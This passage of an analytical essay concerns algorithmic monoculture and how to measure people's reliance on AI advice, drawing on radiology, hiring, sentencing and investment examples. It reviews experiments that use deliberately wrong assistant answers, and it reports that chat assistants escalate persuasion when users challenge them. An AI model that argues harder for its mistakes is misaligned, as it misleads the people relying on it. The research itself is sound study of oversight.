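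The objection about agency takes two opposite forms. One is that a shared algorithm leaves people unable to improve their prospects after a rejection. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a reasonable algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. The other form is that a single target encourages gaming, where people raise their score without becoming better candidates. But when every firm has its own algorithm, people can still choose one firm and game its algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan suggest averaging many algorithms into one, so that a trick that works on only one of them gains little. They conclude that the objection depends on the setting, which seems right. It hardly applies to mammograms, since patients can't change the result by gaining qualifications or learning how the algorithm scores scans.

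They take the objection about information more seriously. One version is that separate judges bring more information than a single algorithm, as in the two hiring models. Another, which they call "perhaps the most compelling" objection, is that a shared algorithm may stop people from finding out about options it underrates.

Suppose treatment A works for 70% of patients and treatment B for 60%, but among the first five patients given each, A works for two and B for three. Doctors who share all their records and choose whichever treatment has the better record will now choose B. As long as B's recorded success rate stays above 40%, nobody tries A again, so nobody discovers the mistake. If several groups of doctors keep separate records after those first patients, one group may have a bad run with B, go back to A and learn that it is better. Hedden and Raghavan prove that in a model of this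 kind, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better option.

Hedden and Raghavan give several reasons to worry less about losing variety. Large platforms deliberately try out uncertain options, and a few users who ignore the recommendations can provide enough information for everyone. In hiring, firms cannot all employ the same favourite, so some must hire candidates further down the list. But when Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring with 100 candidates over 200 rounds, separate assessments still did better than an equally good shared one.

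Their strongest reply is that a shared algorithm could combine everything the separate ones know. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, giving every firm the average of all the firms' estimates produced the best hires. Separate estimates did nearly as well, and an ordinary shared estimate did worse than both. So the informational objection applies only when firms share a single source rather than a pool of many.

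However, someone has to produce the many estimates. Hedden and Raghavan concede that combining every hiring manager's views would require asking each of them, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies a substitute that may take less effort, which is to train several models on one dataset so that they don't all fail the same person. The concession matters even more for an AI adviser, because pooling radiologists' judgments adds information only while radiologists still form their own. The argument for pooling therefore gives a hospital a reason to protect those judgments and then combine them.

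Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the damage, since a firm can profit by finding good people whom its rivals overlook. They cite a result showing that if firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, total welfare is at least half of the best achievable. The loss could therefore be as much as half, though they say it is usually much smaller. A hospital has a weaker incentive than a firm, because it gains little business by catching a tumour that others would have missed. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

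### What to ask about a decision

The value of variety depends most on whether anyone combines the judgments, and by what rule. Averages and majority votes work better when errors fall on different cases. But suppose a hospital calls a woman back if either of two radiologists is worried. The hospital should want variety in their misses, because one radiologist can catch what the other overlooks, but not in their false alarms, because more healthy women are called back when false alarms fall on different scans. If each radiologist would call back 10% of healthy women, together they call back 19% when their false alarms are independent and 10% when they are identical.

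The value of variety also depends on whether a case has one right answer. If it does, variety is useful only for finding that answer. If it doesn't, we can't say that greater agreement reduces error, and differences may reflect people's knowledge or moral views, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues note. Fairness may still require consistency when the decision affects someone else, as when a judge sentences a defendant.

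A shared error is easier to repair than many separate ones, if someone finds it. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to detect when outcomes depend on a single ranking. But firms see only the work of people they hire, so if they all reject the same good applicant, none of them learns that she was good. If one firm disagreed and hired her, her work would be evidence that the others were wrong.

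Finally, failures may be worse when they happen together. Suppose ten investment funds each have a 10% chance of a ruinous year. If their errors are independent, all ten fail in the same year once in ten billion years on average, compared with once in ten years if they all always follow the same advice. An average of individual losses would not show this difference, because one fund fails per year on average in both cases.

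The answers differ across four kinds of decision:

| | Does anyone combine the judgments? | Is there one right answer? | Do errors come to light? | Are simultaneous failures worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second medical opinion | Yes | Usually | Often, but late | Slightly |
| Sentencing | Rarely, mainly on appeal | No | Seldom | Slightly |
| Hiring across firms | Yes, through the market | Partly | Only for people whom someone hires | Slightly |
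| Investment | Yes, through prices | Yes, in hindsight | Often quickly | Much worse |

A second medical opinion exists to catch the first doctor's errors, so AI advice should not make the two doctors more likely to miss the same thing. Suppose two radiologists each miss 30% of cancers, with an error correlation of 0.33. Both miss the same cancer 16% of the time. An AI adviser then reduces each one's misses to 20% but raises the correlation to 0.8, so both now miss the same cancer 17% of the time. A cancer is now much less likely to be missed in a woman who sees one radiologist, but slightly more likely to be missed in a woman who sees both. A hospital in which most women see only one radiologist might reasonably accept this, but a programme that relies on double reading should not.

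In sentencing, by contrast, consistency matters more than variety. One judge normally decides each case, so a defendant gains nothing if another judge would have been more lenient. A tester should welcome a fall in variation between judges on matched cases, as long as the sentences they converge on are defensible. She should still insist on causal independence, because a judge has to respond to circumstances that the adviser never received. Corbo (2026) warns in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* that courts that share one system could overlook extenuating circumstances, but offers no evidence that this has happened. Because sentencing errors seldom come to light, a court could also ask several judges to assess a sample of cases without the adviser. Their disagreements would show where the shared advice needs checking, without making defendants' sentences depend on which judge they get.

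In hiring, a test inside one firm can mislead. In the star example, the first firm to buy the ranking would see its chance of getting the star rise from 42% to 56%. It would not see its competitor's chance fall to 36%, or its own fall to 40% once the competitor bought the ranking too. Only a test that covers several firms can detect the loss. The estimated losses are small with two or three firms, and correlation between recruiters' judgments easily erases them, so a large gain in accuracy should usually outweigh a moderate loss of variety. The case for variety is stronger when there are many firms whose recruiters judge independently.

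Limits on acting alike should be strictest in investment, even if each investor gets good advice. When many funds sell the same asset at once, its price falls and they all get less for it. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wrote that converging methods of credit assessment "failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed". Testers should therefore count how often users make the same trade at the same time, as well as how often they are right.

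Using several vendors may not prevent such crowding. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 agents built on GPT, Claude and Gemini models chose among 20 carriers, with no people involved. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to one carrier, which couldn't serve them all. Splitting the agents among the three vendors had no clearly detectable effect. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity cut concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus, because agents could see when their preferred carrier was full. An investment adviser that showed how many others already held a position might also reduce crowding, though the study didn't test this on investors.

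## Measuring reliance and similarity

Once a hospital has decided how much variety to protect, it needs to measure how closely each radiologist follows the AI's advice and how often the radiologists' errors coincide. The common measures of both are easy to compute, but each can indicate a problem where there is none or miss a real one.

### How far one person moves

For numerical judgments, the usual measure is weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that she moves after seeing it:

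weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a radiologist first estimates a tumour's width at 40 millimetres, a tool estimates 60, and she settles on 46. She has moved 6 of the 20 millimetres between her first estimate and the tool's, so her weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she kept her estimate, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the advice.

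The formula is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate, because it divides by zero. When the two nearly coincide, the result is mostly noise. If she first estimates 58 millimetres, the tool returns 60, and she measures again and gets 61, her weight of advice is 1.5. If she had got 57 instead, it would have been −0.5. Each millimetre of ordinary inconsistency changes the weight by 0.5 when the gap between her first estimate and the advice is 2 millimetres, but by only 0.05 when the gap is 20.

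Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, faced this problem in an experiment where 69 people made forecasts, saw numerical advice and then revised their forecasts. They required a gap of at least five units and cut off weights below 0 and above 1. They also estimated a single weight by a regression in which each round counts in proportion to its squared gap. Suppose the radiologist changes her estimate by 6 millimetres on a scan with a 20-millimetre gap, a weight of 0.3, and by 3 millimetres on a scan with a 2-millimetre gap, a weight of 1.5. The plain average of the weights is 0.9. The regression gives (20 × 6 + 2 × 3) / (20² + 2²) = 0.31, which is a much better description of her reliance on the advice.

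Cutting off extreme weights can distort the average. Someone who ignores the advice but is a little inconsistent might get weights of 0.2 and −0.2 equally often. These average to 0, but if the negative weights are counted as 0, the average rises to 0.1 and the person seems to follow the advice slightly.

Even an accurate weight doesn't show whether she followed the advice too much or too little. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, people weight each source by how precise they believe it is, where precision is one divided by the error variance. Someone who believes the advice is three times as precise as her own estimate should move 75% of the way toward it. A weight of 0.3 is right for someone who believes the advice has about 2.3 times the error variance of her own estimate. An average weight can also hide how she treats individual scans, since 0.5 might mean that she always moves halfway toward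 the advice, or that she copies it on half the scans and ignores it on the rest.

A second adviser that the tester doesn't know about can greatly distort the measured weight. In a study by Liu and Sinchaisri, people who saw advice from two AI sources kept only about a third of the weight on their own first forecast. Suppose the radiologist does the same and splits the rest equally between the tool's 60 and an estimate of 80 from a chat assistant she consulted privately. Starting from 40, she ends at (40 + 60 + 80) / 3 = 60. A tester who knew only about the tool would calculate a weight of 1 and conclude that she had copied the tool's estimate.

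### Following right and wrong advice

Weight of advice can be calculated only for numerical judgments. For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to call a woman back, a tester might report how often the final decision matches the advice. This agreement rate alone does not measure influence. Two radiologists might each agree with a tool on 90 of 100 scans, even though one had reached the same answer on those 90 before seeing the tool's output and changed nothing, while the other had matched it on 70 and then switched to its answer on 20 more. Agreement can also be high because both the radiologist and the tool are accurate. If they are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is 82% when each is right 90% of the time.

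Cases are informative about reliance when a person's first judgment differed from the advice. For these cases, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often people switch to the advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Rarely switching to correct advice indicates under-reliance, and often switching to wrong advice indicates over-reliance.

Suppose a radiologist's first judgment differs from the tool's label on 50 scans. The tool is right on 30 of them, and she switches to its label on 18 of those, or 60%. The tool is wrong on the other 20, and she switches on 8, or 40%, and keeps her own correct judgment on 12. She ends up right on 18 + 12 = 30 of the 50 scans, the same number as if she had always followed the tool.

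A tool's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often a radiologist should switch to its answer when they disagree. If the tool is right on 80% of scans, the radiologist is right on 90%, and their errors are independent, the tool is right in only 31% of their disagreements. For a colleague who is right on 60% of scans, the figure is 73%. A skilled radiologist who rarely switches may therefore be relying on the tool as much as she should.

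The two rates also mix up her ability to tell right advice from wrong with her general willingness to follow advice. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these. It assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less convincing to her, and that she follows it if it is convincing enough. If right and wrong advice differ in how convincing they are on average, but both vary around their averages in the same bell-shaped (normal) way, then:

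d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of right advice she follows, and F is the share of wrong advice she follows. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and is 0 if she can't tell right advice from wrong. Response bias, c, is positive if she tends to reject advice and negative if she tends to accept it.

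For the radiologist who follows 60% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, z(H) is 0.253 and z(F) is −0.253, so d′ is about 0.51 and c is 0. Very different behaviour can come from the same discrimination:

| Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 0.51 | −1.03 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| 22% | 10% | 0.51 | 1.03 |

If a warning about the tool's errors moved her from the top row to the bottom one, her over-reliance would fall from 78% to 10%, but she would be no better at telling wrong advice from right, and she would now reject 78% of right advice. On the 50 scans above, her correct answers would fall from about 31 to about 25. If the tool had been right on 20 of the 50 scans instead of 30, the same warning would have increased her correct answers by the same amount.

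Both d′ and c are unreliable when disagreements are few. If a person follows right advice every time, z(H) is infinite. A common remedy is to add half a case to the number followed and one case to the total, but z(H) then depends on the number of cases. A perfect record gives a z(H) of 1.59 from 8 cases and 2.50 from 80.

People also change their minds without advice. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, doctors diagnosed bowel lesions from video clips, then diagnosed the same lesions with AI advice at least two weeks later. Some of their switches may have been ordinary inconsistency rather than an effect of the advice. In a yes-or-no decision, anyone whose first answer differs from the advice will match it if she switches for any reason. A tester can estimate how much of the switching is inconsistency by having some people judge the same cases twice without advice.

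In other datasets, each person judged either with advice or without it, so individual switches can't be observed. Berger and colleagues instead infer the rates from group averages. If 50% of unaided people disagree with the advice on a case and 30% of people who saw it do, the inferred rate of following is 20/50, or 40%. This method misses switches toward and away from the advice that cancel out. They also set the rate to zero when people with advice disagreed with it more often than unaided people did, which raises the average, and when all the unaided people already agreed with it, which lowers the average.

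With a chat assistant, the tester must first decide what the advice was. In one of the datasets, people judged news headlines after reading replies from ChatGPT 3.5. For 65% of the true headlines, the replies expressed uncertainty. Berger and colleagues follow the original researchers in counting these replies as wrong, which puts the assistant's accuracy at 52%. A reader who believes a true headline after such a reply then counts as having resisted wrong advice, although the assistant took no position.

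### How often a group errs together

The basic measure for a group is error correlation, which also determines the effective number of judges. For yes-or-no decisions by two people with the same error rate p, it has a simple form. If s is the share of one person's errors that the other also makes, the correlation is:

r = (s − p) / (1 − p)

If two radiologists each err on 30% of scans and half of each one's errors are also the other's, the correlation between their errors, r, is (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 0.29. The correlation can mislead when error rates differ. If one radiologist errs on 10% of scans and a colleague errs on those same scans and another 20% of scans, r is only 0.51, even though the colleague can't correct any of the first radiologist's mistakes.

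*Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a shared error index in experiments on lung-cancer diagnosis. For each case a person got wrong, the researchers count how many others in the same condition also got it wrong, then average the counts. If a radiologist errs on two scans, and 4 of her 10 colleagues err on the first and 6 on the second, her index is 5. The paper describes the index as a fraction but calculates it as a count. Dividing by the number of colleagues gives a share, here 50%, that can be compared across groups of different sizes.

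The index falls mechanically when errors become rarer. If errors are independent and all cases are equally hard, the expected share is simply the colleagues' error rate. An adviser that halves everyone's error rate therefore halves the index without making anyone more independent. The index can even fall while errors become more dependent, as in this example with two radiologists:

| | Without the adviser | With the adviser |
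|---|---|---|
| Scans each radiologist gets wrong | 30% | 10% |
| Share of her errors that the other also makes | 50% | 40% |
| Error correlation | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Scans both get wrong | 15% | 4% |
| Scans both would get wrong if errors were independent | 9% | 1% |

A woman who gets two readings is better off with this adviser, because the two radiologists misread the same scan far less often. But without the adviser, they err together 1.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. With it, that ratio rises to 4, so the falling index doesn't show that the adviser preserved the variety of their errors.

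The dependence penalty measures what shared errors cost a committee. It is the accuracy that the committee would have if its members' errors were independent, minus the accuracy that it has. If three members have error rates q₁, q₂ and q₃, the majority of an independent committee would be right with probability:

1 − (q₁q₂ + q₁q₃ + q₂q₃ − 2q₁q₂q₃)

When each member is right 75% of the time, this benchmark is 84.4%, so a committee that is right 80% of the time has a penalty of 4.4 points. He and colleagues simulate their committees by randomly grouping people from the same condition into threes and taking the majority of each group's separate answers on a random scan. They repeat this 5,000 times. The penalty therefore applies to committees whose members never discussed the scan, and discussion might make a committee more or less accurate.

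The penalty also tends to shrink as accuracy rises. If three people who are each right 95% of the time all copy one another, their majority is right 95% of the time, compared with a benchmark of 99.3% if they judged independently. Their penalty of 4.3 points is slightly smaller than that of the committee above, even though that committee's members are only partly dependent. Dividing each penalty by the one that complete copying would produce at the same accuracy corrects for this. The result is 1 for the copiers and 0.47 for the other committee.

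The outcome homogenisation ratio, introduced earlier, makes a similar comparison for the people whom decisions affect. If three firms each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, all three should reject the same 0.8% of those applicants. If all three reject the same 8%, the ratio is 10.

The ratio's maximum depends on the error rate. In this example it is 25, because at most 20% of good applicants can be rejected by every firm. If each firm wrongly rejected 50% of good applicants, the maximum would be 4. *Picking on the Same Person* also discusses dividing the share rejected by every firm by the best firm's error rate, which gives 8 / 20 = 0.4. This version always lies between 0 and 1, but its value for unrelated decisions depends on the error rates. In this example, that value is 0.04.

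The ratio is also unstable when few people fail everywhere. With 100 good applicants, the expected number rejected by all three firms is 0.8, so each person whom all three reject adds 1.25 to the ratio. *Picking on the Same Person* found that trends in the ratio could be erratic for this reason, even in tightly controlled experiments.

A tester also cannot replace the ratio for individuals with a comparison of social groups. Suppose two women and two men apply to two firms, and both firms reject the same woman and the same man and accept the other two. Each firm rejects half of the women and half of the men, so a comparison by sex shows nothing unusual. But half of the applicants get no offer, twice as many as if the firms' decisions were unrelated. In tests on American census data, *Picking on the Same Person* likewise found little homogenisation across racial groups and more across individuals.

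### Errors that coincide without any influence

Differences in difficulty between cases are enough to make people's errors correlate. In the earlier example of easy and hard scans, the radiologists don't influence each other, but any two of them have an error correlation of 0.17, and a committee of three has a dependence penalty of 1.6 points.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) measured how much language models' errors on thousands of multiple-choice questions correlated beyond what the models' accuracy alone would predict. When they also accounted for the difficulty of each question, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

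Nobody observes difficulty directly, so Jo and colleagues estimated it from the models' own mistakes. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, their method treated the questions that all these models failed as simply hard, and the models' errors looked almost unrelated. Correlation appeared as they added other companies' models, which didn't all fail the same questions. They also proved that allowing for enough hidden differences between cases can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

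A tester should therefore judge how hard a scan is by how well radiologists read it without the adviser. If the tester uses readings made with the adviser, a wrong score that misleads nearly all the radiologists will make the scan look hard, and their errors will be attributed to difficulty instead of the adviser. If 20% of unaided radiologists miss a tumour and 70% of those with advice do, the scan's difficulty can't explain all the misses. Jo and colleagues recommend deciding on theoretical grounds what the baseline may account for, then checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines.

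Probability forecasts have another built-in source of correlation, because each forecaster's error on a question is the forecast minus the same outcome, 1 or 0. This probably inflated Spiro's figure of 0.77 for language models. For example, two forecasters might each toss their own coin to choose between 40% and 60%, on questions where half of the events happen. Each forecaster's forecasts have a variance of 0.01 and the outcomes have a variance of 0.25, so each forecaster's errors have a variance of 0.26. The covariance between the two forecasters' errors is 0.25. The error correlation is therefore 0.25 / 0.26 = 0.96, although the forecasts are unrelated.

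The same would happen if radiologists gave suspicion scores from 0 to 100 and a tester subtracted 100 for each woman with cancer and 0 for each healthy woman. One remedy is to correlate the scores separately for women with cancer and women without it. The truth is constant within each group, so it can't affect the correlation. The two coin-tossers' correlation would then be 0, although differences in difficulty between cases would still affect the correlation for real readers. Another remedy is to compare the result with the error correlation of unaided people, using the same definition of error. Spiro compares the 0.77 with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research, which is fair only if that research defined errors the same way.

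### Texts and ideas

When people write reports or propose ideas with a chat assistant, researchers can measure how similar the texts are on average, since there may be no clear errors to count. A language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with related meanings tend to get lists that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

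Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose three reports have the embeddings (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0), each of which has length 5. The cosine for a pair is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by 5 × 5. The first two reports have a similarity of (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and the other pairs have similarities of 0.6 and 0.8, so the average is 0.79. If the average is higher among people who used the assistant than among people who wrote about the same cases unaided, that is a sign of homogenisation.

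This measure doesn't show whether a text is correct, and it can miss small but important differences. "There is a mass in the left breast" and "there is no mass in the left breast" may get very similar embeddings because they share a topic and nearly all their words, but only the first should lead to further tests. An assistant that polishes everyone's prose in the same way can also raise the average similarity without changing anyone's ideas.

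There is also no formula for how similar independently written texts should be, and Jo and colleagues say a suitable baseline for free text remains unclear. A tester therefore has to compare the texts with those of unaided writers. The tester should also have people read a sample of the texts and sort them by recommendation, without telling them who used the assistant.

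## How one person's judgment gives way to advice

A radiologist who often follows wrong advice relies on it too much, but we can't tell why from the frequency alone. She might start from the advice and adjust too little, trust the adviser too much, or want to save effort. She might also feel sure enough to answer when she should decline, find a bad explanation persuasive, or have lost skill by habitually relying on advice. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same scan. The remedy depends on the reason. For example, paying her more for accuracy won't help if she can no longer read a scan alone.

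### Anchoring, deference and saved effort

Anchoring occurs when a number that a person sees first pulls her later estimate towards it, even if the number carries no information. If a tool displays 60 millimetres before a radiologist measures a tumour, she may start near 60 and stop adjusting too soon. A tester can detect this by showing some radiologists a number they know is irrelevant, such as the width of the previous patient's tumour. If their measurements still move towards it, trust in the source can't be the reason. A test closer to practice would show the tool's estimate before radiologists look at the scan in some cases and afterwards in others. But a difference between the two sets of measurements might also mean that radiologists look less carefully when they see the advice first.

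Deference means following a source because one believes it is better. A tester can detect it by giving everyone the same advice but telling some of them that it comes from a more accurate tool. Deference is often reasonable, but people can misjudge how much the adviser adds. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher said that people fail to account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. Suppose a radiologist and a tool are each right on 80% of scans. If their errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If the tool errs on exactly the scans she misreads, they always agree and are still right only 80% of the time.

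A person who accepts advice to save effort could have judged the case herself. Advice will lead her to make mistakes on cases she would get right alone, but she will make fewer of them when she is rewarded for accuracy. In experiments described by Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), Buçinca and colleagues found that people accepted wrong AI suggestions even when they could have decided correctly alone.

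Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people, using seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a puzzle of this type, a racket and a ball cost £11 together, and the racket costs £10 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs £1, but it costs 50p. For each puzzle, people could consult a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, an older model. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale.

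In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when the assistant was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

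Deference and saved effort probably both contributed. People who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow wrong answers, but they reported it after the puzzles, so following the assistant may have increased their trust. People who said they enjoy effortful thinking consulted the assistant less. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people consulted the assistant slightly less often with a 30-second time limit (on 50% of puzzles) than without one (54%), although the limit should have made a shortcut more attractive. That doesn't rule out saved effort, because typing a question to a chat assistant also takes time.

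In the third experiment, some people earned money for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right ones (92.2% against 87.6%). Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′, was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 in the control group, while their bias towards accepting advice was only a little weaker. Some of the improvement came from better puzzle-solving, since they also solved 64.2% of puzzles unaided, against 42.4% in the control group. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, it can't show whether people tried harder or learned that the assistant made mistakes.

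### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

An adviser might also make a radiologist less willing to say that she can't judge a scan, but an experiment that requires an answer to every question can't detect this.

The preprint *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people each faced the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People could type an answer, or decline by writing "I don't know" or leaving a blank. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong. The model gave a brief answer to each question, with no further conversation.

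In the first experiment, 314 people either worked alone or could send each question to the model. Those working alone declined to answer 36% of the time, and those with access to the model declined 6% of the time. The model had failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people and used stored wrong answers instead. This time, those working alone declined 44% of the time, and those with access declined 3% of the time.

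The other three experiments also varied whether people were paid for accuracy. Those in the paid groups gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
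| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, with reminders of the payment rule (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The wrong answers replaced right answers as well as admissions of ignorance. In the last experiment, unpaid people without AI were wrong on 38% of questions, and those with AI were wrong on 92%. Of that 54-point difference, 34 points came from people declining to answer less often and 20 from people giving fewer right answers. Some people with AI must therefore have abandoned, or never looked for, an answer they would have got right alone.

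Paying people for accuracy helped, but not much. When advice was available on request, paid people asked for it less, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in one experiment and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the other. They also gave more right answers than unpaid people who had AI. The researchers had predicted that payment would make people more willing to decline to answer and that AI would weaken this effect, but they found no significant weakening in any of the three experiments. Under the payment rule, the paid people in the last experiment lost an average of 6.5 cents per question with AI and 0.7 cents without it, when they could have lost nothing by declining every question.

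Only the experiment with 812 people measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among unpaid people, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Among paid people, it was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The confidence ratings fit a simpler account at least as well, in which people keep the same threshold and just become surer. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%, so someone who is 74% sure should answer. A tester could separate the two accounts by comparing equally confident people with and without AI. If those with AI answer when they are 30% sure, and those without it decline, the threshold has fallen. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that the mechanism is unsettled, and say that people may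 also trust the AI or see less downside in committing to an answer.

### What deliberately wrong advice can show

Both groups of researchers used wrong advice to distinguish people who copied it from people who checked it, since both would reach the same answer if the advice were right. The researchers also assigned access to AI at random, so their experiments show that the advice caused the extra errors.

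These experiments don't show how often people go wrong in ordinary use. When Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest one but often got the others right. The experiments also don't show that people were foolish to follow the advice. If chat assistants have been right about 80% of the time in someone's experience, she can reasonably be 76% confident in an answer from one, since she can't know that the researchers picked questions the model gets wrong.

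An adviser's effect on average accuracy depends on how often it is right. If Shaw and Nave's assistant had been right on a share *a* of the puzzles, people with access to it would have solved 71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*) per cent of them. People without it solved 45.8%, so an assistant that was right more than 36% of the time would have raised average accuracy, and one that was right 90% of the time would have raised it to 67%. This assumes that people would treat a mostly reliable assistant as they treated one that was right half the time, but they might well check it less. Marcoccia and colleagues likewise leave open whether "I don't know" would become as rare if the advice were usually right.

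For a hospital, results on wrong advice are most useful for estimating what happens when its own tool fails on a scan. The hospital then needs a separate estimate of how often that happens.

### Explanations that persuade

Chat assistants can give reasons for their answers, and some developers now attach written reasons to the output of predictive tools. These reasons might help a radiologist notice a tool's mistake or make the mistake more convincing. To test this, a tester can give some radiologists recommendations alone and others the same recommendations with explanations, then compare how often each group follows the right ones and the wrong ones.

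*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations, making 3,002 decisions in total. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw recommendations with a written rationale. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to decide as it recommended than those who worked alone, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding a rationale made evaluators even more likely to follow the recommendation, but their decisions were no better than with recommendations alone.

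Accounts of this experiment differ on whether people who saw rationales did better than people working alone. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI did better. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports newer findings in which recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. According to Wright, the rationales led evaluators to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel thought should advance, and made them less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. The AI counted as wrong when it disagreed with the panel, so the study doesn't show how the rejected innovations would have fared.

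Explanations also raised reliance more than accuracy in other experiments. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), narratives written by a language model made people rely on AI predictions somewhat more often but made little difference to the accuracy of people's decisions, however persuasive the narratives were. According to *Communications of the ACM*, a 2021 study found that explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct.

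Comparing the reasoning with a placebo, text with no useful content, can also show whether the reasoning persuades people or merely the presence of text. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison and found that the presence of text drove the rise in confidence. The study used a language model as a judge, so a hospital can learn more from its design than from its results.

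A radiologist can also argue with a chat assistant. This gives the assistant another chance to persuade her, though she may think she is checking its advice. Hila Lifshitz, a co-author of "GenAI as a Power Persuader", told MIT Sloan that systems like GPT-4 escalate their persuasion when users challenge them. Testers should therefore include cases in which people question a wrong answer, and record whether the assistant corrects itself or gives a better argument for its mistake.

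### Loss of skill

Unlike the other mechanisms, which operate while the advice is on the screen, loss of skill would appear once the advice is gone. Researchers can test for it by comparing people's unaided accuracy before and after a period of using the adviser. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI adviser is a predictive tool that marks suspicious spots on the live video.

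Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, as described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The researchers looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors had performed without AI, 795 in the three months before their centres introduced an AI tool and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

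The researchers had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, and they did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period. Patients in the later period might have had fewer adenomas, or something else might have changed at the centres. For instance, if doctors tended to use the tool on the patients most likely to have adenomas, their unaided examinations would have found fewer even if their skill had not changed. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but they could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

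A later trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the AI tool, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres wide in 28.3% of examinations before using the tool, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their first.

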